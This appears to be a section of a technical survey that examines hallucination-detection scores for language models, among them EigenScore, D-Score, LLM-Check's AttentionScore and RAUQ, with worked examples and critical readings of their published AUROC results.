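Samples with the same tokens have the same hidden state, so a repeated answer leaves an eigenvalue at its minimum possible value. A new wording raises an eigenvalue above that minimum, even if the meaning is the same. The number of eigenvalues above the minimum can't exceed the number of distinct strings among the samples.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that four answers are paraphrases of one fact, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 between any two. Their EigenScore is −1.39. If instead two answers are "Paris" and two are "Lyon", word for word, and the hidden states of the two cities are perpendicular, the EigenScore is −3.11, so the sample with a real disagreement looks much more certain. With an inference model that classified the paraphrases as equivalent, EigV would be 1 for the first sample and 2 for the second. The measures differ because EigV adds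 up eigenvalues, so small ones contribute little, while EigenScore averages their logarithms, so it depends mainly on how many are close to zero.

Chen and colleagues report eigenvalues for LLaMA-7B's answers to several Natural Questions questions, which show the same effect. (They use base-10 logarithms, which changes the values but not the ranking.) When all ten answers were "electors", the score was −2.63. For a question about a good that can replace another good, the answers were a mixture of "substitute" and "a substitute", and the score was higher, at −2.40. For a question about who sang on a Pink Floyd track, nine answers named Freddie Mercury and one named Claire Torry, and the score was −2.38, so adding an article had almost the same effect as naming a different singer.

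Two other questions received nearly the same score, although the model's answers agreed far more on one than on the other. The first asked when the Church stopped saying mass in Latin. Nine of the ten answers gave 1969, in five different wordings, and the tenth gave 1965. The score was −1.59. The second asked who said "I will not go quietly into the night". The model named Douglas MacArthur, Elvis Presley, Robin Williams, Robert Kennedy and Dwight Eisenhower, and the score was −1.61. One of the eigenvalues above the floor for this question seems to come from the full stop in "robert f. kennedy", which another sample left out. An EigV based on perfect judgements of meaning would be 2 for the first question and 5 for the second.

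The measure can still rank answers well despite this weakness. When a model has low uncertainty about a short factual answer, its samples often repeat the same wording, so varied wording can itself be a sign of uncertainty. However, hidden states do not fully solve the problem of paraphrases. The hidden states of paraphrases may be close together, but the logarithm magnifies any remaining distance.

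### Feature clipping

EigenScore is also low when the model repeats the same wrong answer. When asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered "the detroit red wings" every time, although the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The score was −2.63, the same as for "electors".

Chen and colleagues tried to counter such overconfident answers by changing how the model generates them. They noticed some extreme values in the hidden states of the second-to-last layer and suspected that these encourage the model to repeat itself. Their method, feature clipping, stores the hidden states of 3,000 recent tokens. For each position in the hidden state, it finds the thresholds that cut off the highest and lowest 0.2% of stored values, and it sets any value beyond a threshold to that threshold. The model then continues from the clipped state, so it may produce different answers.

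For LLaMA-7B, clipping raised the AUROC of EigenScore slightly, from 0.793 to 0.804 on CoQA and from 0.759 to 0.765 on Natural Questions. It improved other sampling-based scores by about as much.

The printed examples also raise doubt about what clipping detects. In the Pink Floyd example, all ten answers were "freddie mercury" before clipping. Clipping changed one to "claire torry", a misspelling of the right name, but the score stayed well below −1.74, the cut-off for calling an answer wrong. Clipping pushed the score above the cut-off for a question about who the player is in *Assassin's Creed 4*. The model had answered "Edward Kenway" ten times, and after clipping it also named Connor, Ezio and Alexander Hamilton. Chen and colleagues count this as a success because the dataset's reference answer is "third-person perspective". But Edward Kenway is the game's main character, so clipping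 raised the uncertainty score for a correct answer that the dataset had marked as wrong. Because clipping makes generation less stable, it will expose some confident errors but also make some correct answers look uncertain.

### The results of 2024

The main experiments used CoQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, as Lin and colleagues did, and added SQuAD (5,928 questions), which supplies a passage as CoQA does. The models were LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion parameters and OPT with 6.7 billion. Chen and colleagues labelled answers automatically in two ways. In the first, an answer counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, is above 0.5. In the second, it counts as correct if a separate model's sentence embeddings of the answer and the reference have a cosine similarity above 0.9.

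The table gives AUROCs under the second kind of label. Lexical similarity is the average word overlap between sampled answers. Perplexity here means length-corrected sequence probability, which needs only one answer.

| Questions | Model | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | LLaMA-7B | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.641 |
| CoQA | LLaMA-13B | 0.795 | 0.748 | 0.632 |
| CoQA | OPT-6.7B | 0.765 | 0.712 | 0.609 |
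| SQuAD | LLaMA-7B | 0.815 | 0.749 | 0.575 |
| SQuAD | LLaMA-13B | 0.838 | 0.774 | 0.591 |
| SQuAD | OPT-6.7B | 0.817 | 0.728 | 0.584 |
| Natural Questions | LLaMA-7B | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
| Natural Questions | LLaMA-13B | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.735 |
| Natural Questions | OPT-6.7B | 0.779 | 0.715 | 0.764 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-7B | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.836 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-13B | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.847 |
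| TriviaQA | OPT-6.7B | 0.803 | 0.782 | 0.826 |

Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that EigenScore had an AUROC between 0.765 and 0.838, far above chance with thousands of questions per dataset. Its advantage over scores that need less computation varies much more. When the model has a passage to read, EigenScore beats perplexity by 0.16 to 0.25. The lead shrinks to between 0.015 and 0.047 on Natural Questions, and perplexity is ahead for all three models on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the TriviaQA result to the dataset's very short answers, for which averaging token probabilities already works well. Even the original results therefore give only modest support for sampling ten answers to closed-book questions.

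They also report that EigenScore beats semantic entropy on CoQA, for example 0.712 against 0.649 for LLaMA-7B with five samples. This comparison is weaker than those in the table because they took the semantic entropy figures from another paper instead of running the method on their own samples.

The results also depend on the correctness labels. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, raising the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the AUROC of EigenScore from 0.764 to 0.835. This may be because strict word-overlap labels mark long answers as wrong even when they contain the right fact, and long answers also vary more in wording, which raises EigenScore. Answer length would then bias both the label and the score. Agnimo and colleagues mention that the choice of correctness label and answer length are both known to influence such comparisons.

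### Different formulas under one name

Later studies report weaker results for EigenScore, but they did not all compute it the same way. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) kept the formula from *INSIDE* but sampled five answers instead of ten. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, drew five answers at temperature 1, and for methods based on hidden states it averages over the answer's tokens by default. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) used the last token at the final layer, divided the matrix by d, and left out the factor 1/K. Its formula also appears to subtract the average of the sampled answers, whereas *INSIDE* subtracts each answer's own mean.

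Leaving out 1/K cannot change the ranking if every question has the same number of samples. Each of the other choices can.

Centring the hidden states by subtracting their average across answers removes whatever the answers have in common. In the two-answer example, α replaces the eigenvalue 1 + ρ + α. If all answers are identical, every eigenvalue is exactly α, so all questions with unanimous answers get the same score. With the original centring, their scores can differ because the top eigenvalue still depends on the length of the hidden state. This is why the ten copies of "Edward Kenway" scored −2.67 while the ten copies of "electors" scored −2.63. The order among unanimous questions then reflects something other than disagreement, which can raise or lower the AUROC when many questions are unanimous.

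The eigenvalues depend on whether the hidden state for each answer comes from its last token or from an average over all its tokens. Suppose two answers are "The service launched in 1998" and "The service launched in 1999", and each word is one token. Because attention is causal, the first four tokens have identical hidden states in both answers, and only the last one differs. Averaging over the five tokens shrinks the difference between the answers to a fifth, and the smaller eigenvalue, which depends on the square of the difference, shrinks by a factor of about 25 before α is added. Using the last token avoids this, but Aiersilan stopped generation at 64 tokens, and if that limit cuts an answer off, the last token may be any word in the middle of a sentence.

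The model computes next-token probabilities directly from the final layer's hidden state. At the end of an answer, that state may therefore reflect what comes next, such as a full stop, more than the answer itself. This would fit the poor results that Chen and colleagues found for the last layers.

Dividing the matrix by d gives the same ranking as multiplying α by d instead. For a model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, an α of 0.001 then acts like 4.1. Whether that is large depends on the length of the hidden states, which varies between layers and models. In the example with four answers, raising α from 0.001 to 0.1 reverses the order, with the four paraphrases scoring −0.87 and the two cities −0.78. A larger α thus makes the score less sensitive to wording. But if α is much larger than all the eigenvalues of Σ, the score depends almost entirely on their sum. With the original centring,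 that sum is the total squared length of the hidden states, which contains no information about disagreement.

A weak result for one of these variants is therefore only indirect evidence about the score in *INSIDE*. Aiersilan's AUROCs for EigenScore were near chance, mostly between 0.49 and 0.53, but they also come from a paired-label test, in which the model's own samples have little bearing on the answer being judged.

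The differences in formula do not fully explain the drop. Chatterjee and colleagues used the original formula, and their AUROCs for two base Llama models ranged from 0.54 on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, to 0.81 on TriviaQA. Fewer samples, newer models and different prompts may account for some of the drop. Even so, a score that works only with the right layer, token and regulariser is harder to use on a new model, because choosing them well requires questions with known answers.

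### The spectrum of a single answer

Eigenvalues of hidden states can also describe a single answer. The hidden states of the answer's tokens form the columns of a matrix H. The singular values of H, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of HᵀH, measure how far the hidden states extend in each of their main directions. LLM-Check, a 2024 set of detectors better known for its attention-based score, includes a Hidden Score based on the average size of these values.

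*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) counts the large singular values instead. The D-Score is the number of singular values that are at least σ₁/τ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and τ is a chosen number greater than 1. With τ = 5 and singular values of 10, 4, 3 and 0.5, the threshold is 2, so the D-Score is 3. Doubling every hidden state would raise EigenScore but leave the D-Score unchanged.

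Both single-answer scores are answer-level and need only one pass through the model. They measure how varied the tokens are within an answer, whereas EigenScore measures how much several answers disagree. Raimondi and colleagues suppose that when a text conflicts with what the model has learned, the hidden states represent both the claim and some trace of the conflict, which adds directions. They prove that the D-Score rises if the added directions are strong enough and perpendicular to the existing ones. They do not prove that false statements produce such directions, but treat this as a hypothesis to test.

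The tests used texts that human annotators had checked for hallucinations. On FAVA-Annotation, a collection of model outputs with marked factual errors, the D-Score had an AUROC of 0.629 for Llama-2-7B, 0.670 for Llama-3-8B and 0.639 for Vicuna-7B. The Hidden Score's AUROC ranged from 0.571 to 0.584. On summaries from RAGTruth, where an error is a statement that the source text doesn't support, the AUROC ranged from 0.573 to 0.615 for the D-Score and from 0.519 to 0.550 for the Hidden Score.

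The reported percentages for FAVA-Annotation are consistent with a test set of 334 texts, half of them with errors. On such a set, an uninformative score would fall between about 0.44 and 0.56. The D-Score is above that range for every model, but Raimondi and colleagues report only the best layer for each model, and the best of some thirty layers will exceed 0.5 more often than a layer fixed in advance. For Llama-3-8B, they show that many neighbouring layers and values of τ perform similarly, so a lucky pick is less likely for that model.

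A more serious concern is that part of the D-Score's AUROC may come from text length. The D-Score cannot exceed the number of tokens, so longer texts can reach higher values, and they also have more chances to contain an error. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that the score may partly reflect length and complexity, and they suggest comparing texts of similar length in future work.

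## Scores read directly from attention weights

Attention weights, which the model already computes when it processes a text, can also be used to score a single answer. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) introduces AttentionScore, which is calculated from these weights. With a 7-billion-parameter model, computing AttentionScore at all 32 layers took 0.22 seconds per text, while EigenScore took about 98 seconds, including the time to draw extra samples. AttentionScore also had the highest AUROC in the paper's main test. However, its formula uses only a small part of each attention matrix, and that part changes for many reasons besides error.

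### How LLM-Check works

When a model answers a question incorrectly, some of its other sampled answers are often right. Sriramanan and colleagues conclude that the model contains some information about the truth and responds internally to false statements, even in its own answer. In their conference slides, they describe this sensitivity as "acutely reflected" in the attention mechanism.

The method feeds the question and the finished answer through a model in one pass, a technique called teacher forcing, and records the attention matrices. The text is already fixed, so the model that scores it need not be the one that wrote it. For a layer with a attention heads and a text of T tokens,

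AttentionScore = (1/(aT)) Σₕ Σₜ log Aₕ(t, t)

where Aₕ(t, t) is the weight that token t gives to itself in head h. In LLM-Check a higher score is a sign of error.

Sriramanan and colleagues computed the score at every layer and reported the best one. For Llama-2-7B, layers 19 to 23 came close to the best result, but the AUROC varied widely from one layer to the next. They found that the pattern across layers was similar whether they used 5, 20 or 50 labelled pairs of texts or the full dataset, so a user might need only a few labelled examples to choose a layer. However, some of that agreement is automatic because the small sets were drawn from the full one.

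### Only the diagonal counts

LLM-Check presents AttentionScore as an eigenvalue analysis. The attention matrix A is triangular, so det(A − λI) is the product of the terms A(t, t) − λ, and the eigenvalues of A are its diagonal entries. The log determinant of A is therefore the sum of the logs of the diagonal weights.

AttentionScore uses only the diagonal weights, which measure each token's attention to itself. In a text of 200 tokens, these are 200 of the 20,100 weights on or below the diagonal in each head. Since each row sums to 1, the diagonal weight determines the total attention to earlier tokens, but not how it is divided among them. When a model answers "Portugal" to the question about fado, the answer token may attend to "fado", to "country" or to a comma. The score is the same in all three cases if the token's weight on itself is the same.

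The eigenvectors would contain some of the missing information, but Sriramanan and colleagues set them aside, arguing that eigenvectors with distinct eigenvalues are orthogonal. That is true of symmetric matrices, but attention matrices are not symmetric. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, and its eigenvectors (1, 1) and (0, 1) are 45 degrees apart. Describing AttentionScore in terms of eigenvalues is correct but adds nothing, since the score is the average log of each token's attention weight on itself.

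This weight also depends on the other tokens. The model first computes a match score s(t, u) between token t and each token u up to and including t, and then converts these into weights that sum to 1:

log A(t, t) = s(t, t) − log Σᵤ exp s(t, u)

The diagonal weight falls whenever an earlier token becomes a better match, even if s(t, t) stays the same.

LLM-Check compares two texts about the television special *The Ballad of Big Al*, one with the correct title and one that calls it "The Song of Big Al". The average log diagonal weight over the title is −5.85 for the correct version and −5.42 for the incorrect one, which correspond to typical weights of 0.29% and 0.44%. The word "The" has the same value in both, −4.99, because attention is causal and the texts are identical up to that point. Sriramanan and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the model detects the error. But the prompt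 included reference texts, one of which began with the correct title, so the tokens of that title had earlier copies to attend to, which could have drawn weight away from the diagonal. This explanation would not apply to a closed-book question, which has no reference text.

### Dependence on length

Suppose that attention is uniform, so that each token spreads its weight evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. The t-th token then gives itself a weight of 1/t, and the sum of the logs is

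−(ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln T) = −ln T!

| Tokens | Sum of log diagonal weights | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −42.3 | −2.1 |
| 200 | −863.2 | −4.3 |

Dividing by the number of tokens removes most but not all of the effect of length. Under uniform attention, the mean for a long text of T tokens is close to 1 − ln T, so doubling the length lowers it by about 0.7, more than the gap of 0.43 between the two Big Al titles. Real attention is not uniform. If every token's attention weight on itself were 5%, the mean would be −3.0 at any length. The mean is therefore free of length effects only if the diagonal weights do not shrink as the text goes on.

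LM-Polygraph, a software library of uncertainty scores, computes AttentionScore differently from LLM-Check. Agnimo and colleagues checked the code and found that it sums over the tokens instead of averaging, includes the prompt tokens by default, and uses the middle layer unless the user picks another. It also negates the sum, so low diagonal weights raise the score. A longer text therefore looks more uncertain, whereas LLM-Check's version makes it look less uncertain under uniform attention. Agnimo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 between the LM-Polygraph score and the number of tokens. If longer answers contain more errors, such a score can rank answers better than chance through length alone.

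For short factual answers, most of the sum comes from the question. The prompts in Agnimo and colleagues' closed-book test averaged about 38 tokens and the reference answers about 6. Under uniform attention, the prompt would contribute 103 to a total of 125, or 82%. Because attention is causal, the prompt's contribution is identical for every answer to the same question. AttentionScore therefore behaves much like a question-level score in this setting, although it is formally an answer-level one.

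### Disagreement about the sign

Because of its minus sign, LM-Polygraph treats smaller diagonal weights as evidence of a wrong answer, whereas Sriramanan and colleagues expect wrong answers to have larger ones. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, average over tokens as LLM-Check does, but like LM-Polygraph they suspect errors when the diagonal weights are small. They reason that high self-attention means the model is building coherently on its previous inference. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, because a diagonal weight measures a token's attention to itself, not to earlier tokens.

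Lu and colleagues tested the score on long chains of reasoning about internet standards and reported an AUROC of 0.459, with a margin of 0.071. That is near chance, and reversing the score's sign would not change this. Researchers who use the same formula disagree about the direction in which doubt changes attention, which a theory of the effect should at least predict.

### The results of 2024

The main test used 334 texts from FAVA-Annotation, half of them with factual errors, and gave the model no reference texts. AttentionScore had an AUROC of 0.723 with Llama-2-7B, 0.717 with Vicuna-7B and 0.682 with Llama-3-8B. The table compares the main test with the other tests in LLM-Check, all with Llama-2-7B as the scoring model.

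| Texts | AttentionScore | Best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| FAVA-Annotation, no references | 0.723 | 0.590 (EigenScore) |
| RAGTruth summaries by the scoring model | 0.542 | 0.541 (Hidden Score) |
| RAGTruth summaries by four other models | 0.583 | 0.572 (Hidden Score) |
| FAVA training texts with inserted errors | 0.696 | 0.770 (token entropy) |

Picking the best layer cannot explain the first result. If all 32 layers did no better than chance and were independent, the best would typically reach about 0.57 on 334 texts. Even so, a cut-off that flagged 5% of the correct texts caught only 15% of the texts with errors.

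The comparison with scores that take little compute is less reliable. For perplexity and two scores based on token entropy, the paper reports identical AUROC, accuracy and detection rate for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. That is very unlikely for two different models and suggests a copying error. The Vicuna-7B figures are different, and perplexity is far behind there too, at 0.540.

The result is much weaker with references. The percentages for Llama-2-7B's own summaries are consistent with a test set of 442 texts, on which an uninformative score would fall between 0.45 and 0.55. AttentionScore's reported 0.542 is within that range, even though it comes from the best layer. AttentionScore did better on summaries by other models, reaching 0.635 for GPT-4, but that figure seems to be based on only 54 texts, where chance alone would give between 0.34 and 0.66.

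The training texts from FAVA are correct passages into which GPT-3 inserted errors. On these texts, token entropy beat AttentionScore by 0.07 with Llama-2, and a different version of token entropy beat it by a similar margin with Llama-3. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that inserting errors may disturb the probabilities of the whole text, which would favour scores based on token probabilities.

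A further test used AttentionScore to detect errors in 1,908 sentences from GPT-3's biographies of real people. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.80, a modest improvement over the 0.73 that an uninformative score would get, which equals the share of sentences with errors.

None of these tests used short closed-book answers. FAVA-Annotation consists of longer passages, and three models scored the same passages, so at least two of them scored text they had not written. Its results show how a model responds to false text, which may differ from the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

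### Which faults raise the score

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested AttentionScore on texts with one deliberate fault at a time. Each text followed a template that repeated a question and gave a number as the answer. The questions were about multiplication, the dates of historical events, or how often a word appeared in a sequence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then processed the texts. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer for the most severe version of each fault. The three kinds of question are combined, and higher scores count as signs of a fault.

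| Fault | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The number is wrong | 0.60 |
| The answer contains a word such as "probably" | 0.66 |
| The text answers a different question | 0.96 |
| The text breaks off early | 0.83 |
| The text repeats the answer with conflicting numbers | 0.08 |

Length may explain the last two rows. Shorter texts tend to have a higher average log diagonal weight, so breaking off early would raise it and repetition would lower it. Copying probably contributes too, because the score would rise when words have fewer earlier copies to attend to. An answer that repeats its own sentence has more of these copies, and one that restates a different question from the one in the prompt has fewer than usual. The score was much less sensitive to a wrong number than to changes in the surrounding text, and it ranked the most openly inconsistent answers as the most reliable.

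Mixing subjects also lowered the AUROC. For wrong numbers alone, it was 0.86 on multiplication, 0.75 on dates and 0.65 on counting, but 0.60 when Yeats and colleagues combined them, because the typical score differed between subjects. Sriramanan and colleagues had concluded that their score was consistent across domains, since its average was −4.97, −4.94 and −5.12 on three parts of FAVA-Annotation. Whether those differences are small depends on how far apart the scores of right and wrong texts are, and in the Big Al example those scores also differed by only a few tenths.

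### Attention entropy

Lu and colleagues also summarise AttentionScore as a measure of dispersed attention. Attention entropy is a better fit for that description. For token t it is

H(t) = − Σᵤ A(t, u) ln A(t, u)

where the sum runs over the token itself and all earlier ones. It is 0 when all the weight goes to one token and reaches its maximum, ln t, when the weight is uniform. A score for the whole text averages H(t) over tokens and heads.

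The two matrices below have the same diagonal but differ elsewhere. The values are made up, and 0 stands for a very small weight.

| Token | Weights in matrix P | Weights in matrix Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8, 0, 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0.1 |
| AttentionScore | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| Mean attention entropy | 0.77 | 0.38 |

AttentionScore is the same for both matrices, because the diagonal weights multiply to 0.01 in each. Attention entropy is twice as high for P, where later tokens attend to several earlier ones. Conversely, the rows (0.9, 0, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, 0, 0.9) have the same entropy, but the log of the last weight is −2.3 in the first and −0.1 in the second.

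Entropy does not depend on which tokens receive the weight. If the fourth token in Q gave 0.9 to the second token instead of the first, its entropy would stay the same, even if the second token were the key word of the question. Entropy also grows with length. Under uniform attention, its mean is ln(T!) / T, the negative of AttentionScore, so it rises from 2.1 for 20 tokens to 4.3 for 200.

When a model is given a passage, a researcher may want the entropy of the attention over that passage alone. *AggTruth* (2025) treats the weights on passage tokens as pseudo-probabilities and adds one entry for the weight that falls outside the passage. Rescaling the passage weights to sum to 1 would hide how much attention the passage received. Two passage tokens with weights of 0.02 each would have the same entropy as two with weights of 0.4 each. With the extra entry, the entropies are 0.20 and 1.05.

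### From an unsure model to a changed weight

Such a score can detect errors only if the model's internal state reflects that an answer is doubtful and this difference in state affects its attention. The effect must reach the weights the score uses and remain after averaging over heads. Other influences on those weights must also be small enough not to mask it.

Right answers among the other samples are some evidence that the model is uncertain. This evidence is missing for consistent errors, where the model repeats a wrong answer in nearly every sample, as LLaMA-7B did with the Detroit Red Wings. Timing is also a problem for AttentionScore. A model chooses each token from the hidden state of the previous token, and computes the new token's attention weight on itself only afterwards, when it processes that token to predict the next one. The weight may still reflect a reaction to a bad choice,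 but the token probabilities reflect the uncertainty of the choice itself more directly.

Attention weights may not change even when a model represents uncertainty internally. An attention head multiplies each weight by a vector representing the content of the token attended to, then adds up the results. The weights control how much information moves from one token to another, not whether the information is true. For example, a model asked who has won the most Stanley Cups has to use the words "Stanley Cups" whether it then retrieves the right answer, Montreal, or a wrong one, such as Detroit. The mistake may lie in the content that moves, or in the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately. LLM-Check leaves that part out because it involves no interaction between tokens.

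Heads also have different functions. Some mostly attend to the preceding token, and others match the current word to earlier copies of it. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) finds that for most heads the weights on preceding tokens stay low throughout an answer, whether or not it is correct. Averaging such heads with a few informative ones weakens the signal. If uncertainty raises the diagonal weight in some heads and lowers it in others, the average may not change.

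Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is, and this token is called an attention sink. A common explanation is that the weights have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to puts its weight where it does little harm. These heads can strongly affect AttentionScore because it uses the logarithm of the diagonal weights. Suppose that a head puts 0.95 on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over ten others, including the current one, so the diagonal weight is 0.005. If the sink's share rises to 0.99, the diagonal weight falls to 0.001 and its logarithm drops by 1.61. In a second head, the diagonal weight doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 in response to an error, which raises its logarithm by 0.69. The average over the two heads falls by 0.46, even though the logarithm rose in the only head that responded to the error.

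Length, repeated wording and subject also change the diagonal weights. In tests by Yeats and colleagues, some of these had a far larger effect on the weights than whether the number was right.

### Signals in particular heads

These objections apply to an average over all heads, so particular heads could still carry a signal. In an example from the paper on uncertainty-aware heads, a model was asked what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII. The model said a falcon, but the reference answer is gloves and a dagger. In a few heads, the weight on the immediately preceding token was sensitive to the error. Across many answers, certain heads gave the preceding token more weight on average when the answer was correct. AttentionScore does not use this weight, which sits just below the diagonal of the attention matrix.

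*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) supports the same conclusion. On six question sets, AttentionScore had an AUROC between about 0.49 and 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B, lower than the other features the paper took from the same attention matrices. Even attention sinks may be useful, since *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sink-based method that outperforms AttentionScore. Using such signals generally requires selecting heads or training a classifier on answers already marked right or wrong.

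Yeats and colleagues found that a wrong number does affect the diagonal weights, but differences between texts hide this effect in the raw score. They made six copies of each text, changing the number by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5, and computed AttentionScore for each copy. They then measured how many standard deviations the original text's score lay from the average of the copies. Length, subject and wording are nearly the same in all the copies, so they largely cancel out. For the smallest errors, with the three subjects combined, this raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.89 at the best layer. The correction requires knowing which words are the answer and having plausible alternatives for them, which is easy for numbers but harder for names or explanations.

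## Attention combined with token probabilities or a trained classifier

AttentionScore gives every head equal weight and ignores the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Later methods relax one of these restrictions, either by combining attention with token probabilities or by training a classifier on answers already marked right or wrong. Reported AUROCs are much higher for both kinds than for AttentionScore. But each adds a second source of information, so a high AUROC doesn't show that attention contributed much. Measuring attention's contribution requires comparing each method with the added information alone.

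### Weighting the log-probabilities

Lin, Trivedi and Sun, who proposed EigV, published contextualised sequence likelihood in 2024. It uses attention to decide how much each answer token counts. Agnimo and colleagues group it with AttentionScore among the methods that need a model's internal states. In simplified form, with weights wᵢ that come from attention and add up to 1, the uncertainty score is

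−Σ wᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th answer token. Suppose a model answers "Detroit Red Wings" with token probabilities of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.99. It was unsure which team to name, but once it had written "Detroit", the rest was almost certain. Equal weights give a score of 0.33. If the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the score rises to 0.74, because the token that carries the fact now dominates.

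Attention here only redistributes weight among the tokens. If the model gives every token of a wrong answer a probability near 1, the uncertainty score is close to 0 whatever the weights are.

### The RAUQ recursion

In RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), a drop in attention can lower the confidence even when the probabilities are high. The method needs no labelled answers. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* uses it in the example of Henry VIII's falcon.

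In each layer, RAUQ picks the head that gives the most attention, on average over the answer, to the immediately preceding token. Let aᵢ be that head's weight from token i to token i − 1. The confidence in each token is then

c₁ = p₁

cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁ for i > 1

where α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The second term carries doubt forward. A model that has made an unlikely choice may be very sure of the words that follow from it, so their probabilities alone would hide the problem. The layer's uncertainty score is the average of −log cᵢ over the N answer tokens, and the final score is the highest one among the layers in the middle third of the model.

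With α = 0.2, the setting for models without instruction tuning, and made-up attention weights, the "Detroit Red Wings" answer works out as follows:

| Token | Probability pᵢ | Attention to previous token aᵢ | Confidence cᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Detroit" | 0.40 | – | 0.40 |
| "Red" | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.35 |
| "Wings" | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.37 |

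The layer's score is 0.99. If the model had given "Detroit" a probability of 0.95, the score would be 0.46, so the first token's lower probability adds 0.54. In an ordinary average of log-probabilities, it adds 0.29. If the attention weight from "Wings" to "Red" fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the score would rise from 0.99 to 1.15. If the chosen head in a second layer had weights of 0.3 and 0.2, that layer would score 1.19, which would become the final score.

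The recursion also depends on length, although it divides by N. If every token has probability 1 and every attention weight is 0.5, a one-token answer scores 0, a three-token answer scores 0.44 and a ten-token answer scores 0.88. The longer answers therefore look less certain, even though every token has probability 1. Attention does not affect the score of a one-token answer, so RAUQ ranks such answers exactly as sequence probability does.

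The RAUQ paper cites LLM-Check as the most principled earlier work but wrongly describes LLM-Check's score as built from attention to the previous token. LLM-Check's eigenvalue argument covers only the diagonal attention weights (each token's attention to itself), which RAUQ doesn't use, so the case for RAUQ depends on its test results.

### What attention adds to the probabilities

The tests cover seven question-answering datasets, three for summarization and two for translation. The table gives the average AUROC over the question-answering datasets, which include trivia, science, medicine, arithmetic and questions about a supplied passage.

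| Model | RAUQ | Sequence probability | EigV | Semantic entropy | AttentionScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.724 | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.661 | 0.497 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.705 | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.680 | 0.522 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.519 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.534 |

RAUQ scores much higher than AttentionScore, which is near chance for all four models, but only 0.005 to 0.013 higher than sequence probability. The paper gives no margin of error for these average scores. On factual questions, sequence probability alone ranks answers almost as well as RAUQ.

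The paper's main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). A system discards the answers with the highest uncertainty scores, and the PRR is the resulting improvement in the average quality of the remaining answers, as a share of the improvement a perfect ranking would achieve. Chance gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On TriviaQA, RAUQ did not beat sequence probability on any of the four models in the table, with PRRs of 0.522, 0.608, 0.633 and 0.674 against 0.527, 0.610, 0.649 and 0.674. Its clearest gains were on translation. For German to English with Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ reached 0.509, against 0.459 for sequence probability.

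Several ablations take RAUQ apart. These are PRRs for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Version | TriviaQA | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Full RAUQ | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Attention weight set to 1 | 0.514 | 0.330 |
| Attention kept, but no carry-over from earlier tokens | 0.517 | 0.388 |
| Probability multiplied by attention | 0.330 | 0.322 |
| Average log-probability only (α = 1) | 0.506 | 0.370 |
| AttentionScore on answer tokens, selected heads only | 0.151 | 0.144 |

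A plain average of log-probabilities is a fairer baseline for RAUQ than RAUQ with its attention weight set to 1. RAUQ scores 0.043 higher than the plain average across the twelve datasets and 0.016 higher on TriviaQA. Setting the weight to 1 removes attention and lowers RAUQ's average score by 0.083, but it also changes the recursion. With α = 0.2, four-fifths of each token's confidence then comes undiminished from the tokens before it, and the result is worse than the plain average.

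Even this gain may not come from information about the answer in the attention weights. An attention weight below 1 reduces the carry-over, but so would a constant such as 0.5, which none of the reported variants uses. In another test, the researchers replaced the attention weights with importance scores computed from gradients, and the average PRR on seven datasets fell only from 0.444 to 0.440. They consider this encouraging for models without standard attention, but it could equally mean that the exact multiplier hardly matters.

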